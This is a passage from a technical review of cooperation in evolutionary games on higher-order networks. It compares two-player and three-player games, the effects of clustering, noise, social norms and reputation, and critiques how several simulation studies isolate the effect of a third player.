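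This is almost the reverse of the Civilini result, where a mixture and full defection are the stable outcomes. The difference comes from the sign of Q, which for trios in the model of Llabrés and colleagues equals −(r/3)(ω₃ − 1)² and so is never positive. The gain curve can therefore bend upwards but never downwards, and full defection and a mixture cannot both be stable in a well-mixed population. Knowing only that a game is nonlinear is not enough to predict what trios will do.

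A triangular lattice allows a closer comparison, because each player has six neighbours and plays six games, whether on links or in triangles. Villegas and Meloni used T = 1.1 in both cases, and G = 0.25 and W = 0.5 in the trios, which made Q negative at the values of S they studied. Cooperators survived once S exceeded about 0.038 in pairs and about 0.262 in trios. Here the three-player game made cooperation considerably harder, though its triangles also overlap, which may affect the threshold.

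In all these models, a player who cooperates in pairs must also cooperate in trios. In *Drivers of cooperation in social dilemmas on higher-order networks*, Sadekar, Civilini and colleagues (2025) instead give players a separate strategy for each group size, so Ana could work in the shared garden but refuse to trade favours with Ben. They find that coupling between the two kinds of game, especially when pairs are nested inside trios, can raise cooperation beyond what a single strategy allows.

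## Games in which a third player changes the stakes between two others

Sadekar and colleagues let players behave differently in pairs and in trios. Guo, Jia and colleagues let players choose separately for each neighbour, so Ana can cooperate with Ben and defect against Cleo. In their three-player interaction, which has no shared pool, Ana and Ben still play a two-player game with each other, but how Cleo treats them determines which game they play.

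### One round of play

The simulations use 2,000 players on the network grown out of triangles, with a share φ of the triangles filled. Players in an unfilled triangle play Game 1. In a filled triangle, two players play Game 2 if the third treats them alike, by cooperating with both or defecting against both. They play Game 3 if the third cooperates with only one of them. Guo and colleagues reason that people may behave differently towards someone depending on whether a third person treats the two of them equally.

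Suppose Games 1 and 3 are the same prisoner's dilemma, with T = 1.2 and S = −0.2, and Game 2 is a stag hunt with T = 0.2 and S = −0.5. Ana, Ben and Cleo form a filled triangle, while Ana, Ben and Dan form a triangle of links. Everyone cooperates with everyone, except that Ben defects against Ana.

The link between Ana and Ben belongs to both triangles. In the filled triangle, they play Game 2 because Cleo treats them alike, and Ana gets −0.5. In the other triangle, they play Game 1 and she gets −0.2. Her payoff on the link is the average of the two, −0.35. Ana and Cleo play Game 3 because Ben treats them differently, and Ana gets 1. She also gets 1 from Game 1 with Dan. Her total payoff is the average over her three links, 0.55. If Cleo started defecting against Ben, Ana and Ben would play Game 3 instead of Game 2, and Ana's payoff would rise to 0.60, even though she and Ben still behaved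 the same way towards each other.

With very little noise (K = 0.01), each player may then copy the way their best-paid neighbour treats them and apply it to all their own neighbours. If these four players have no other links, their payoffs are:

| | Triangle with Cleo filled | Both triangles made of links |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | 0.55 | 0.60 |
| Ben | 0.90 | 1.07 |
| Cleo | 1 | 1 |
| Dan | 1 | 1 |

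Filling one triangle changes which strategy spreads. In the first column, Cleo and Dan earn the most. Both cooperate with Ben, so he almost certainly stops defecting against Ana. In the second column, Ben earns the most. He defects only against Ana, but she copies what he does to her and starts defecting against everyone.

### Cooperation can rise or fall

Guo and colleagues gave Games 1 and 3 the same payoffs throughout their phase diagrams, with T at 0.8 or 1.2 and S at 0.2 or −0.2. They varied T in Game 2 from 0 to 2 and set its S to 0.5 or −0.5. This covers every pairing of the four dilemmas. As φ rises, cooperation changes as follows:

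| Game 2 | Games 1 and 3 are harmony games | Games 1 and 3 are a harder dilemma |
|---|---|---|
| Harmony | stays high | rises from defection to cooperation |
| Stag hunt | stays high | rises to cooperation if T in Game 2 is low enough |
| Snowdrift | falls | depends on T in Game 2 |
| Prisoner's dilemma | falls further | defection prevails |

The last two entries in the right-hand column draw on *Social norms and cooperation in higher-order networks*, which repeated the simulations with 300 players and averaged five runs. When Games 1 and 3 were prisoner's dilemmas and Game 2 was a snowdrift game, more filled triangles raised cooperation if T in Game 2 was close to 1 and lowered it if T was close to 2.

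Majhi, Perc and Ghosh (2022), in *Dynamics on higher-order networks*, highlight a case where a stag hunt as Game 2 lets cooperation survive a prisoner's dilemma. On its own, a harmony game leads to cooperation, whereas a stag hunt can also end in defection. But an ordinary stag hunt would produce the same limit on T. With S = −0.5, the tipping point in a well-mixed population is 0.5/(1.5 − T). Cooperators need to start at 38 per cent of the population when T is 0.2, 50 per cent when T is 0.5 and 83 per cent when T is 0.9.

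The starting state therefore matters, but Guo and colleagues computed their phase diagrams for a single network and a single initial condition. They report qualitatively similar behaviour for other network sizes, mean degrees and values of K, and the repetition with 300 players also supports the general pattern. Neither check shows how far the boundaries between defection and cooperation would move if more or fewer players cooperated at the start.

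### Changing majorities and mixed behaviour

Cooperation is steady at values of φ where one strategy dominates and fluctuates at values in between, most strongly at the transition. Guo and colleagues followed several populations over time, using a stag hunt with T = 0.2 as Game 2. When Games 1 and 3 were also stag hunts, one strategy dominated at φ = 0.05 and at φ = 0.95, while cooperators and defectors alternated as the majority at φ = 0.4. When Games 1 and 3 were snowdrift games, this alternation occurred at φ = 0.775. Each strategy's share averaged one half in the alternating populations, although one or the other was ahead for long periods. Guo and colleagues compare this to American presidential elections, in which swing voters decide which of two parties wins.

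They also measured how differently players treat their neighbours. For a player who cooperates with some neighbours and defects against others, the index is

1 − |number of defections − number of cooperations| / number of neighbours.

Strategy diversity is the average, over all players, of a measure that is 0 for a player who treats everyone alike and 1 for a player who splits evenly. It increased with K, and with φ even when there was little noise. At higher K, however, diversity peaked at the transition and then declined as φ rose further, which is an exception to Guo and colleagues' conclusion that more group interaction "always promotes diverse strategic identities".

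The effect of the noise K may come partly from the copying rule. A player who copied a neighbour's behaviour on all links at once would treat everyone alike afterwards, so noise could hardly increase diversity. If each link has its own chance of changing, noise leaves some links changed and others not, which fits the results better.

### Would ordinary links do the same?

Guo and colleagues write that the coexistence they found "can't be explained by any pairwise schemes, no matter the network of contacts". They base this claim on a comparison with φ = 0, where everyone plays only Game 1. But filling triangles both lets the third player influence the other two and introduces Game 2. In the four-player example, Ben stops defecting because exploiting Ana in Game 2 gives him a payoff of 0.2 instead of 1.2. He would have the same reason to stop if a coin toss, rather than Cleo's behaviour, had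 selected Game 2.

A fair control would therefore have Game 2 played on ordinary links as often as it is played in the filled triangles. The model already includes a close approximation, in which Game 3 has the same payoffs as Game 2 and the third player no longer matters. Every link then has its own fixed two-player game, whose payoffs are the average of Games 1 and 2 over the triangles that contain the link. This version is pairwise and uses the same network and copying rule.

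This control might give results similar to the original model's. Game 3 occurs only if someone treats two partners differently, and the share of neighbour pairs that a player treats differently can't exceed the player's diversity index. Average diversity reaches only about 0.15 in the plotted results, so, as a rough estimate, players in filled triangles face Game 2 at least 85 per cent of the time. If nobody distinguished between partners, they would always face Game 2, and the original model would be identical to the control. Game 3 should be more common at the start if players' choices on each link are random, because players then treat the two neighbours differently in half of all pairs. That could affect which outcome a bistable population reaches.

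A simple calculation shows how much Game 2 can do by itself. Suppose everyone meets everyone, a share φ of the games are the stag hunt and the rest are the prisoner's dilemma from the example. The average gain from cooperating is then that of a single two-player game, with T and S averaged over the two. A population that starts with half its players cooperating moves towards full cooperation if

φ > 0.4 / (0.9 − T₂),

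where T₂ is the temptation in Game 2. The threshold is 0.57 when T₂ is 0.2. If T₂ is above 0.5, no value of φ is high enough. A random mixture of two pairwise games therefore also produces a change from defection to cooperation, and only when the stag hunt is mild enough.

The calculation is much less accurate when Games 1 and 3 are snowdrift games. It predicts at least half cooperators at every φ, and full cooperation from φ = 0.2 upward when T₂ = 0.2. In the simulations, defection dominated when there were no filled triangles (φ = 0), and the majority was still alternating at φ = 0.775. Because the mismatch already exists at φ = 0, the third player can't be its only cause.

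Local comparisons probably account for much of this effect. In this snowdrift game, a lone cooperator earns 0.2 from each defecting neighbour, which is more than defectors earn in a well-mixed population when cooperators are rare. On the network, a defecting neighbour with k links gets 1.2 from the cooperator and nothing from the others, so its average is 1.2/k. If the neighbour has fewer than six links, as about 86 per cent of players do, this average is higher than 0.2 and the cooperator copies the defector. Only simulations with the same network and copying rule can show whether the third player has an additional effect.

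Other pairwise studies also show that averaging two games can be misleading on a network. In *Evolutionary mixed games in structured populations*, Amaral, Wardil and colleagues (2016) simulated 10,000 players who drew one of two games at random for each pairwise interaction. The games had the same T but different S. When both values of S were within 0.2 of their average, the level of cooperation matched that of the average game. When they were further apart, the mixture often produced more cooperation than the average game, with increases of almost 0.3 on random networks. On a square lattice with simultaneous updating, cooperators survived at T = 1.04, although none survive there in the average game.

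The games in Guo and colleagues' model can differ by up to 1.2 in T and 0.7 in S, so the average game is not a reliable substitute for the control. Amaral and colleagues redrew the game at each interaction, whereas a filled triangle stays filled. In *Different perceptions of social dilemmas* (2014), some players always received a higher or lower S than the rest, and cooperation also increased on lattices and on networks with hubs. Mixtures of pairwise games can therefore increase cooperation without a third player.

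*Evolutionary dynamics with game transitions* (2019) finds that, under death-birth updating, games that change over time cannot promote cooperation if the changes are independent of what players do. In a filled triangle, the game between two players depends on what the third does, so the third player could still affect cooperation. A comparison with the control would isolate the effect of this dependence, provided that Game 2 is equally common in both versions.

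### Coexistence without filled triangles

As Pérez-Reche objected, a single pairwise baseline can't rule out every pairwise scheme, and coexistence also occurs in pairwise games. The alternating majorities are more unusual, but a separate strategy for each neighbour may be enough to cause them. In *Diverse strategic identities induce dynamical states in evolutionary games*, Sendiña-Nadal, Leyva and colleagues (2020) studied players who could use different strategies with different partners. They found that cooperation and defection coexisted in changing proportions and that the dominant strategy could shift across the whole population. The results held across network types, network sizes and updating rules. Three of these researchers also worked on the study by Guo and colleagues, published a year later.

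Guo and colleagues also allowed separate strategies at φ = 0 and still found defection, so separate strategies alone are not sufficient for cooperation at every choice of payoffs. Their simulations support the narrower claim that, on this network and with this copying rule, a population that defects when it plays only Game 1 can become cooperative when filled triangles introduce a more favourable Game 2. They do not show that this change requires a third player.

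### Social norms

*Social norms and cooperation in higher-order networks* adds a second way for third players to matter. When Ana decides how to treat Ben, she looks at how their common partners in filled triangles treat him. If at least half of them cooperate with Ben, the group verdict is cooperation, and otherwise it is defection. Ana has one of four norms, each of which overrides copying for one of the two verdicts:

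| Norm | When it applies | What the player does |
|---|---|---|
| "Kick Jimmy when he is down" | the group defects | defect |
| "Send in the cavalry" | the group defects | cooperate |
| "Add the icing on the cake" | the group cooperates | cooperate |
| "Envy breeds hate" | the group cooperates | defect |

In all other cases, Ana follows the original rule and copies how her neighbour with the highest payoff treats her. Players also copy norms from their neighbours with the highest payoffs. More filled triangles therefore change both the games people play and how often they base their choices on norms.

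The study reports more cooperation with norms than without them at the same payoffs and the same φ. The difference is clearest when Games 1 and 3 are prisoner's dilemmas and Game 2 is a snowdrift game. Filling triangles could raise or lower cooperation without norms, but always raised it with them. Some of this increase is built into the model, because anyone who holds the "cavalry" norm must cooperate with a person whom the group treats badly. As long as that norm survives, cooperation can't disappear completely from the filled triangles.

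Even with norms, a harsh Game 2 put cooperation at a disadvantage. In one set of runs, all three games were prisoner's dilemmas, with a temptation of 1.95 in Game 2 and 1.2 in the others. Cooperation prevailed when 60 per cent of triangles were filled, the majority alternated between cooperation and defection at 75 per cent, and defection prevailed at 95 per cent.

A further version filled every triangle and let players see each neighbour only with probability q. Players also sometimes mistook cooperation for defection or the reverse, but this had little effect. The two cooperative norms were more common when q was about 0.2 than when players saw every neighbour, and cooperation was highest at a moderate q. The study suggests that privacy hides some defection, which stops it from spreading through the norms.

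### Reputation and coupled networks

Du, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Edge-based reputation promotes cooperation in simplicial complexes*, kept the three games but changed how players choose whom to copy. Ana now considers copying the neighbour with the best reputation instead of the one with the highest payoff. She scores each neighbour from 0 to 100, raising the score when that neighbour cooperates with her and lowering it when the neighbour defects. Only 90 per cent of the old score carries over each round. A neighbour's reputation combines Ana's score with the average score given by their common neighbours. She still compares payoffs using the Fermi rule before she copies anyone.

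Each simulation had 500 players, and the results are averages over five networks. Ana's own experience supported cooperation better than other people's opinions did. Du and colleagues attribute this to information from common neighbours taking longer to reflect a change in someone's behaviour. The copying rule may also contribute. A neighbour with a high score from Ana has usually cooperated with her, so if she copies how that neighbour treats her, she will usually copy cooperation.

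When Games 1 and 3 were prisoner's dilemmas, the effect of filling triangles again depended on Game 2. Du and colleagues gave personal experience a weight of 20 per cent and measured the share of triangles in which all three players cooperated with one another. Filling all triangles instead of half increased this share when the temptation in Game 2 was 0.5 and reduced it when the temptation was 1.5. They attribute this to filled triangles amplifying good reputations in the first case and bad ones in the second. But a temptation of 1.5 is also higher than the 1.2 in Game 1, so filling triangles makes the dilemma harsher even without any effect on reputation. When players relied entirely on their own experience, cooperation stayed level or fell only slightly as more triangles were filled.

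Not all studies of simplicial complexes find that filled triangles help cooperation. In *Utility coupling promotes cooperation in multiplayer snowdrift games on interdependent simplicial networks*, Wang, Guo and colleagues (2023) simulated snowdrift games on two networks, where a player's success also depended on payoffs in the other network. Stronger coupling raised cooperation, but more filled triangles lowered it. Despite this loss, cooperation remained higher on the coupled networks than on any isolated one.

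However, adding a third player to a snowdrift game does not always change the outcome. Majhi, Perc and Ghosh describe a model with both two-player and three-player snowdrift games on a network that adapts during play. The three-player games did not change the stability of the equilibria.

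## How clustering affects pairwise games and group games

Triangles of links can help cooperators even when nobody plays a three-player game. A network with many filled triangles usually has many triangles of links, so the effect of the links may be wrongly attributed to three-player games. How much the triangles of links help depends heavily on noise.

### How triangles of links protect cooperators

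Szabó and colleagues simulated pairwise games on three lattices where every player has four neighbours. The square lattice has no triangles, so its clustering coefficient is 0. The kagome lattice consists of triangles that meet at their corners, so each player belongs to two of them, and the coefficient is 1/3. The third lattice consists of cliques of four fully linked players, each with one more link to a player in a nearby clique, and its coefficient is 1/2. Two cooperators get 1 each, a defector gets T from a cooperator, and all other payoffs are practically 0. Players add up their payoffs and update their strategies with the Fermi rule.

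On the square lattice, cooperators survive the highest temptation T when the noise K is about 0.32. As K approaches zero, this maximum T falls to 1, where the dilemma ends. On the kagome lattice, cooperators always do better with less noise, and they survive up to T = 1.5 when there is none.

Vukov, Szabó and Szolnoki (2006), in *Cooperation in noisy case*, explain this difference using a random network of triangles that meet at their corners. Suppose Ana, Ben and Cleo form one triangle and are the only cooperators. Ana's other triangle contains Dan and Eve, who defect. With very little noise, cooperation can spread as follows:

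- Ana, Ben and Cleo earn 2 each, while Dan and Eve earn only T each, all of it from Ana. Dan copies Ana.
- Ana now earns 3. Dan earns only 1 and may soon defect again. Eve exploits both of them and earns 2T.
- If T is below 1.5, Eve earns less than Ana and will probably copy her before Dan changes back. Ana, Dan and Eve then form a second triangle of cooperators, from which the process can continue.

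A square block of four cooperators on the square lattice also earns 2 per player and can recruit a neighbouring defector, which raises the recruiter's payoff to 3. But a second defector, who exploits both the recruit and the block, is linked to another member of the block rather than to the recruiter. That member still earns 2, while the defector earns 2T, so the defector keeps defecting and may convert that member. In a triangle, the second defector is always linked to the recruiter, whose payoff has just risen.

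The lattice of cliques has the highest clustering coefficient of the three networks, yet its results are almost the same as the square lattice's, so high clustering alone is not enough to help cooperators. Szabó and colleagues conjecture that, without noise, cooperators survive only where overlapping triangles extend across the whole network. Their preliminary results for the triangular lattice and for a square lattice with eight neighbours agree with this. A chain where each player is linked to the nearest two players on each side is an exception, because it switches abruptly from full cooperation to full defection as T rises. According to *Evolutionary games on graphs*, imitation in one dimension makes blocks of the favoured strategy grow until everyone uses it.

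Longer loops reduce the benefit of triangles because they allow growing branches of cooperators to meet, and a defector between two branches can exploit both. The random network of triangles has fewer such loops than the kagome lattice, so it supports cooperation better. Triangles also stop being an advantage when noise (K) is high. Above a K of about 0.4, the best network for cooperation among the four that Vukov and colleagues compare is a random one with almost no triangles.

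### Triangles around hubs

These networks give every player the same number of neighbours. Assenza, Gómez-Gardeñes and Latora (2008), in *Enhancement of cooperation in highly clustered scale-free networks*, tested whether clustering also helps when there are hubs. They built Holme–Kim networks of 5,000 players with average clustering coefficients from 0 to 0.65. All the networks had the same distribution of number of neighbours, and hubs did not tend to link to other hubs. Players summed their payoffs and copied a random neighbour only if that neighbour earned more.

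In the most clustered networks, nearly everyone cooperated up to T = 2. Without clustering, cooperation declined steadily as T rose. Cooperation in the most clustered networks collapsed between T = 2 and T = 2.5, while a few cooperators persisted at higher values of T in the other networks. This reversal lies outside the usual prisoner's dilemma, because when T exceeds 2, a cooperator and a defector together earn more than two cooperators.

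Assenza and colleagues attribute the benefit to triangles that contain a hub and two players with few links. In an unclustered network, such players depend on the hub for their payoffs and tend to copy it. If they are also linked to each other, they can still earn something when the hub starts defecting, so they are less likely to follow it. But once defectors enter a clustered network, they spread among players with many links and players with few, which explains the sudden collapse.

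### Pairs against larger groups

Szolnoki, Perc and Szabó (2009), in *Topology independent impact of noise on cooperation in spatial public goods games*, asked whether group games need triangles too. They compared linear public goods games played in pairs with those played in centred groups, which consist of a player and all its neighbours. Players added up the payoffs from all their groups, then compared themselves with one linked neighbour. Half the players cooperated at the start.

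| Network | Triangles | Group sizes | Best noise level in pairs | Best noise level in larger groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square lattice | none | 2 and 5 | intermediate | close to zero |
| Honeycomb lattice | none | 2 and 4 | intermediate | close to zero |
| Random, four neighbours each | very few | 2 and 5 | intermediate | close to zero |
| Triangular lattice | many, overlapping | 2 and 7 | close to zero | close to zero |

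Conditions are best for cooperation when cooperators survive at the lowest multiplication factor R. When players interact in pairs on the square lattice, the network gives cooperators no advantage at very low or very high noise, and they need R to reach the group size g. In groups of five, the threshold value of R keeps falling as noise approaches zero. On the triangular lattice, the threshold already falls this way in pairs, and larger groups only shift its values.

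Szolnoki and colleagues divided both R and K by group size, and this choice affects which group size appears to do better. At K/g = 0.1 on the square lattice, cooperators survive at a lower R/g in groups of five than in pairs, although they need a slightly higher R/g to take over completely. Without dividing R by group size, groups of five need a higher value, about 3.7, whereas pairs never need more than 2. The finding about noise does not depend on this choice, because dividing K or R by a constant stretches a curve but cannot turn one with a dip in the middle into one that keeps falling.

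### Partners without a link

Their explanation is that shared groups connect players who have no link. On the square lattice, two diagonally adjacent players have no link, but both belong to the groups centred on their two common neighbours. Group games therefore behave as if the lattice had triangles.

When the group game is decomposed into donation games, two players play one donation game for each group they share. On the square lattice, each player plays two games with each of four neighbours, two with each of four diagonal players and one with each of the four players two steps away in a straight line. A player, a neighbour and a diagonal player now form a triangle of pairwise games, although the diagonal players still cannot copy each other. *Cooperation in regular lattices* (Flores, Amaral and colleagues, 2022) similarly rewrites the standard game as a single game with a wider, weighted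 neighbourhood. The effect that Szolnoki and colleagues found therefore comes from having more partners, and pairwise games with the same 12 partners would also produce it.

Flores and colleagues also simulated a version that helps test this explanation. Players earned only from the group centred on themselves, so groups on the square lattice still had five members, but unlinked players no longer affected each other's payoffs. With almost no noise (K = 0.001), cooperators died out on the square lattice whenever R was below g, just as they do in pairwise games. On the kagome lattice, which has the same group size, cooperators could coexist with defectors once R/g exceeded about one half. A larger group alone therefore doesn't remove the need for triangles. When players earned from all their groups, shared neighbours did not always help.

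### What carries over to groups of three

The players in a triangle of a simplicial complex are already linked to each other, so filling the triangle gives none of them a new partner. The mechanism of Szolnoki and colleagues, which connects unlinked players, therefore does not apply. It could apply to a group of three only if two of the members could not copy each other, as when a player on a chain forms a group with its two neighbours.

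Triangles of links also protect cooperators in the group game. On the random network of triangles, each link belongs to exactly one triangle. If every triangle is filled, the linear public goods game is equivalent to one donation game on each link, so the steps with Ana, Dan and Eve can be repeated with the new payoffs. Ana first earns 4R/3 − 2 and Dan earns R/3, so Dan copies her if R exceeds 2. Ana then earns 5R/3 − 2 and Eve earns 2R/3, so Eve also copies her if R exceeds 2. This threshold corresponds to a donation-game ratio of 4, the same as in pairwise play on these links, so filling the triangles gives cooperators no extra protection.

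This calculation assumes almost no noise and a single starting triangle of cooperators. Starting from a random mixture could change the threshold, but the threshold for the equivalent pairwise games would change by the same amount.

### Very large groups and unequal shares

In *Group-size effects on the evolution of cooperation*, Szolnoki and Perc (2011) increased group size on the square lattice from five players to 445. The threshold for R/g fell as groups grew and showed no sign of approaching the well-mixed value of 1. Cooperators in groups of 301 still died out at R/g = 0.24, an R of about 72, so the lower threshold doesn't mean that a smaller R was enough.

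The threshold depended strongly on whom players could copy. It was lowest when they could copy only their four nearest neighbours, higher when they could copy anyone in the group centred on them, and highest when they could copy anyone in any of their groups. In the last case, cooperators died out in groups of 445 even at R/g = 0.6. Large groups therefore help cooperation most when players earn from many people they cannot copy. If the members of a filled triangle can all copy one another, each can copy everyone they earn from in that triangle.

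With large groups, stopping a simulation too early would also have made cooperation look successful. Cooperators at first drove defectors almost to extinction, even at values of R where cooperation eventually died out. The few remaining defectors then earned so much from their mostly cooperative groups that they took over the population.

In *Does strong heterogeneity promote cooperation by group interactions?*, Perc (2011) gave some players larger shares of the public good than others. The networks were the square lattice, the triangular lattice and a random network with four neighbours per player. On the square lattice, the survival threshold was R = 3.74 when shares were almost equal. Spreading the shares evenly over a range lowered it to 2.45 at a moderate spread and 0.45 at an extreme spread. At the extreme spread, however, the game was no longer meaningful because some players effectively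 received more than their group had produced.

An exponential distribution, in which a few players receive very large shares, gave almost the same survival threshold as the even one but less cooperation above it. Perc contrasts this with earlier work on pairwise games, where strong inequality had helped cooperation more. The study includes no pairwise simulations, so other differences between the two models could also explain the contrast.

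Perc also concludes that clustering matters little in group games, because the triangular lattice did only slightly better than the other two networks. But players on the triangular lattice have six neighbours instead of four and play in groups of seven instead of five, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of clustering. The review by Battiston and colleagues reports that clustering and tight communities can keep cooperators alive at low multiplication factors in public goods games too.

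### Clustering under weak selection

The effect of clustering is easier to isolate under weak selection, where formulas are available. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2023) show in *Imitation dynamics on networks with incomplete information* that when all players have the same number of neighbours, the critical ratio for donation games depends on population size and the number of neighbours, but not on clustering. The protection that triangles give cooperation in pairwise games at low noise therefore disappears under weak selection.

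In centred groups, clustering does matter. For large populations under death-birth updating, Wang and Su give the threshold

R = g² / ((g − 2)C + g + 2),

where C is the clustering coefficient and g = k + 1. Without triangles, this is the (k + 1)²/(k + 3) rule. Applying the formula to the three lattices of Szabó and colleagues gives a different ranking from the one at low noise:

| Lattice, four neighbours each | C | Highest T in pairs without noise | Critical b/c in donation games, weak selection | Critical R in centred groups, weak selection |
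|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square | 0 | 1 | 4 | 3.57 |
| Kagome | 1/3 | 1.5 | 4 | 3.13 |
| Four-player cliques | 1/2 | 1 | 4 | 2.94 |

The lattice of cliques is now the best of the three, although its triangles gave cooperators no lasting protection in pairwise games without noise.

Wang and Su say the clustering term arises because, under death-birth updating, competitors for a vacancy are two steps apart, as are some of the partners in a centred group. In their derivation, clustering affects only how closely a cooperator's strategy matches those of the players two steps from its competitor. More triangles make a match less likely, so a competing defector collects less from cooperators outside its immediate neighbourhood. The term is absent in donation games, where players earn only from direct neighbours. Under pairwise comparison, players compete directly with a neighbour, and the group threshold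 equals g whatever the clustering.

The term is also absent for linear games in filled triangles that share no links, because these games reduce to donation games. Filling every triangle on the kagome lattice therefore gives the usual threshold of R = 2 for two trios per player, but the threshold could change if the triangles were rearranged to share links.

In Wang and Su's calculations for stars, the effect of clustering depends on the copying rule. In a large star, where each outer player is linked only to the hub, the threshold for centred groups is 4 under both death-birth updating and pairwise comparison. Linking the outer players in pairs creates triangles that all meet at the hub. The threshold then falls to 3.375 under death-birth updating but rises to 5.25 under pairwise comparison. An outer player in this network breaks even on contributions at R = 4.5, so only death-birth updating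 favours cooperation while contributing still lowers that player's own payoff.

Randomly rewiring a ring of 100 players with four neighbours each reduced clustering and raised the threshold, but the increase was notable only under death-birth updating. Under pairwise comparison with summed payoffs, the threshold fell. These results are averages over 1,000 networks at each rewiring rate. Clustering is not the only thing that changes, because rewiring also creates shortcuts and gives players different numbers of neighbours.

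Copying rules between these two extremes produce another apparent effect of clustering. Wang, Zhou and colleagues let players give some weight to their own payoff and consult only some of their neighbours. In centred groups, consulting more neighbours and giving less weight to one's own payoff helps cooperation if clustering exceeds a critical value, and hinders it otherwise. That critical value is

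(k² + k + 2 − 2N) / ((N − 1)(k − 1)).

With four neighbours per player, the threshold clustering coefficient is positive only in populations of fewer than 11. In larger populations, every possible clustering coefficient exceeds this threshold, so consulting more neighbours helps even without triangles. The reversal that the study reports for low clustering therefore applies only when players have many neighbours relative to the population size.

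### Pairwise and group games on real networks

Wang and Su also compared centred groups with donation games on four real networks. The networks represent alliances among 16 tribes in New Guinea, 29 pupils' preferred work partners, feeding relations among 69 groups of organisms in the Everglades, and physical contact among 17 barn swallows. Wang and Su calculated thresholds under three copying rules, with both averaged and summed payoffs, and divided each threshold by the mean number of neighbours.

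For the tribes, the threshold is 1.83 to 2.33 in centred groups. In donation games, it is either at least 23.26 or negative, and a negative value means that no benefit is large enough. For the swallows, the threshold is 1.58 to 2.24 in centred groups and either at least 8.94 or negative in donation games. Wang and Su conclude that public goods games could be a promising way for cooperation to emerge in real populations.

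As on some of the small networks, however, the group thresholds can be so high that contributors already get back more than they put in. The tribes have 7.25 neighbours on average, and their group thresholds for R are between about 13 and 17, while the average group has only 8.25 members and the whole population has 16. The gap between the group and pairwise thresholds is therefore weak evidence about whether group play or clustering helps people cooperate when doing so leaves them worse off.

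## Overlapping triangles compared with scattered ones

Filling the triangles of a clustered network creates three-player games and also makes many of them overlap. To separate these two effects, Rao and Huang kept the links and the number of three-player games the same and changed only where the games were played. In their closed version, they filled every triangle of the triangle-grown network. In their scattered version, randomly chosen trios play the three-player games, and most of their members have no links to one another.

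### Payoffs in pairs and trios

Each linked pair plays a linear public goods game with multiplication factor r, so a player who contributes 1 gets r/2 back. In a trio with n cooperators, every member receives

3αr(n/3)^γ,

and each cooperator pays 1. The weight α is 0.1 or 0.2. The exponent γ determines whether each further cooperator adds less to the return than the one before (γ = 0.5) or more (γ = 2). When all three cooperate, the return is 3αr for either exponent. Rao and Huang also tested a payoff that gives this full return when all three cooperate and nothing otherwise. With α = 0.2 and r = 2.8, each member of a trio receives:

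| Form of the return | One cooperator | Two cooperators | Three cooperators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diminishing (γ = 0.5) | 0.97 | 1.37 | 1.68 |
| Increasing (γ = 2) | 0.19 | 0.75 | 1.68 |
| Only if all three cooperate | 0 | 0 | 1.68 |

In the first two rows, each additional cooperator in a trio raises its own return by less than the 1 it contributes, so it always loses by contributing. A contributor in a pair gets back 1.4 and so gains. The simulated transitions to cooperation occur at about this value of r, where gains in pairs offset losses in trios, so they provide little evidence about populations in which every game is a dilemma.

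### A small shift in the threshold and a large change in outcomes

The table gives the values of r at which cooperation takes hold in the simulations when α = 0.2. For comparison, the second column gives the value at which contributing breaks even in a population where everyone meets everyone, half the players cooperate and each plays the average number of games, four pairwise and three in trios.

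| Form of the return | Everyone meets everyone | Scattered trios | Closed triangles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diminishing | 2.74 | 2.78 | 2.86 |
| Increasing | 2.69 | 2.75 | 2.82 |
| Only if all three cooperate | 2.86 | 2.86 | 2.94 |

The results for scattered trios stay close to the well-mixed calculation. Closed triangles need an r about 3 per cent higher than scattered trios for all three payoffs.

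The outcomes of individual runs differ much more. With diminishing returns, 3,000 runs near the transition give a single peak at intermediate levels of cooperation in both versions, although the peak is broader with closed triangles. In the well-mixed calculation for this case, the stable share of cooperators also rises gradually, from zero at r = 2.30 to one at r = 3.00. With increasing returns, and with the payoff that requires all three to cooperate, most populations with scattered triangles end near full defection or full cooperation, while those with closed triangles end at widely varying levels in between.

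Rao and Huang also tested for hysteresis, where the outcome depends on whether r has been rising or falling. They raised r in steps of 0.02, starting each simulation from the final state of the previous one, and then lowered it in the same way. With increasing returns, the rising and falling scans of the scattered version followed clearly different curves, and the gap did not shrink when they increased the population from 500 to 800. In the closed version, the gap was much narrower but still present at the larger size. With diminishing returns, neither version showed visible hysteresis.

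The paper concludes that closed triangles break up the two stable outcomes into many long-lasting intermediate states. As evidence, it compares pairs of runs by the share of players who ended with the same strategy in both. With scattered trios and increasing returns, this share was often very high or very low, depending on whether the two runs had ended at the same extreme. With closed triangles it was usually intermediate, so the runs did not converge on one arrangement of cooperators.

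It is less clear how long the intermediate states last. Each run has 150,000 updates, which in a population of 500 gives each player about 300 chances to change strategy. Selection is also weak. With increasing returns, r = 2.75 and 30 per cent cooperators, a defector in a well-mixed population earns on average only about 0.04 more than a cooperator. At K = 1, that difference raises the probability of copying the defector from 50 to 51 per cent. Some intermediate populations may therefore still be drifting towards one extreme when the simulation stops, and only longer runs could rule this out.

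If the pattern does last, the sudden onset of cooperation that Civilini and colleagues found on random hypergraphs may not occur in more clustered populations, because their groups were scattered too.

### Starting with a few cooperators

To find out why closed triangles have this effect, Rao and Huang placed a chosen number of cooperators in a population of defectors, using the increasing-returns payoff. The initial cooperators were either random players, the players in the most trios or the players in the fewest. They ran each setting 1,000 times, with 100,000 updates per run, and counted cooperation as surviving if its final share exceeded 15 per cent and as taking over if it exceeded 85 per cent. Other cut-offs gave similar results.

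When 10 to 20 per cent of players cooperated at the start, cooperation rarely survived in the scattered version, wherever the cooperators were. It survived much more often in the closed version, especially when the initial cooperators were the players in the most trios. When 30 to 50 per cent cooperated at the start, cooperation did better in the scattered version, where it took over increasingly often as the initial share rose. It rarely took over in the closed version.

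Rao and Huang attribute both results to how the benefits of cooperation are distributed. In overlapping triangles, cooperators keep rewarding the same few neighbours, which protects a small group of cooperators but gives players elsewhere little reason to cooperate. Scattered triangles spread the benefits across the network, so a small group gets too little support to survive, but a large enough one can spread cooperation to the whole population.

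The seeding experiment also changes how often other players consider copying the initial cooperators. In the closed version, a player with k links belongs to k − 1 triangles, so the players in the most trios also have the most links. In a large triangle-grown network, the best-connected 10 per cent of players hold about 36 per cent of all link ends. In the scattered version, the 10 per cent of players in the most trios account for about 17 per cent of all partnerships. Cooperators may therefore survive better in the closed version partly because they start where many players can copy them. Llabrés and colleagues also found that the initial placement of cooperators matters on hypergraphs where some players belong to far more groups than others.

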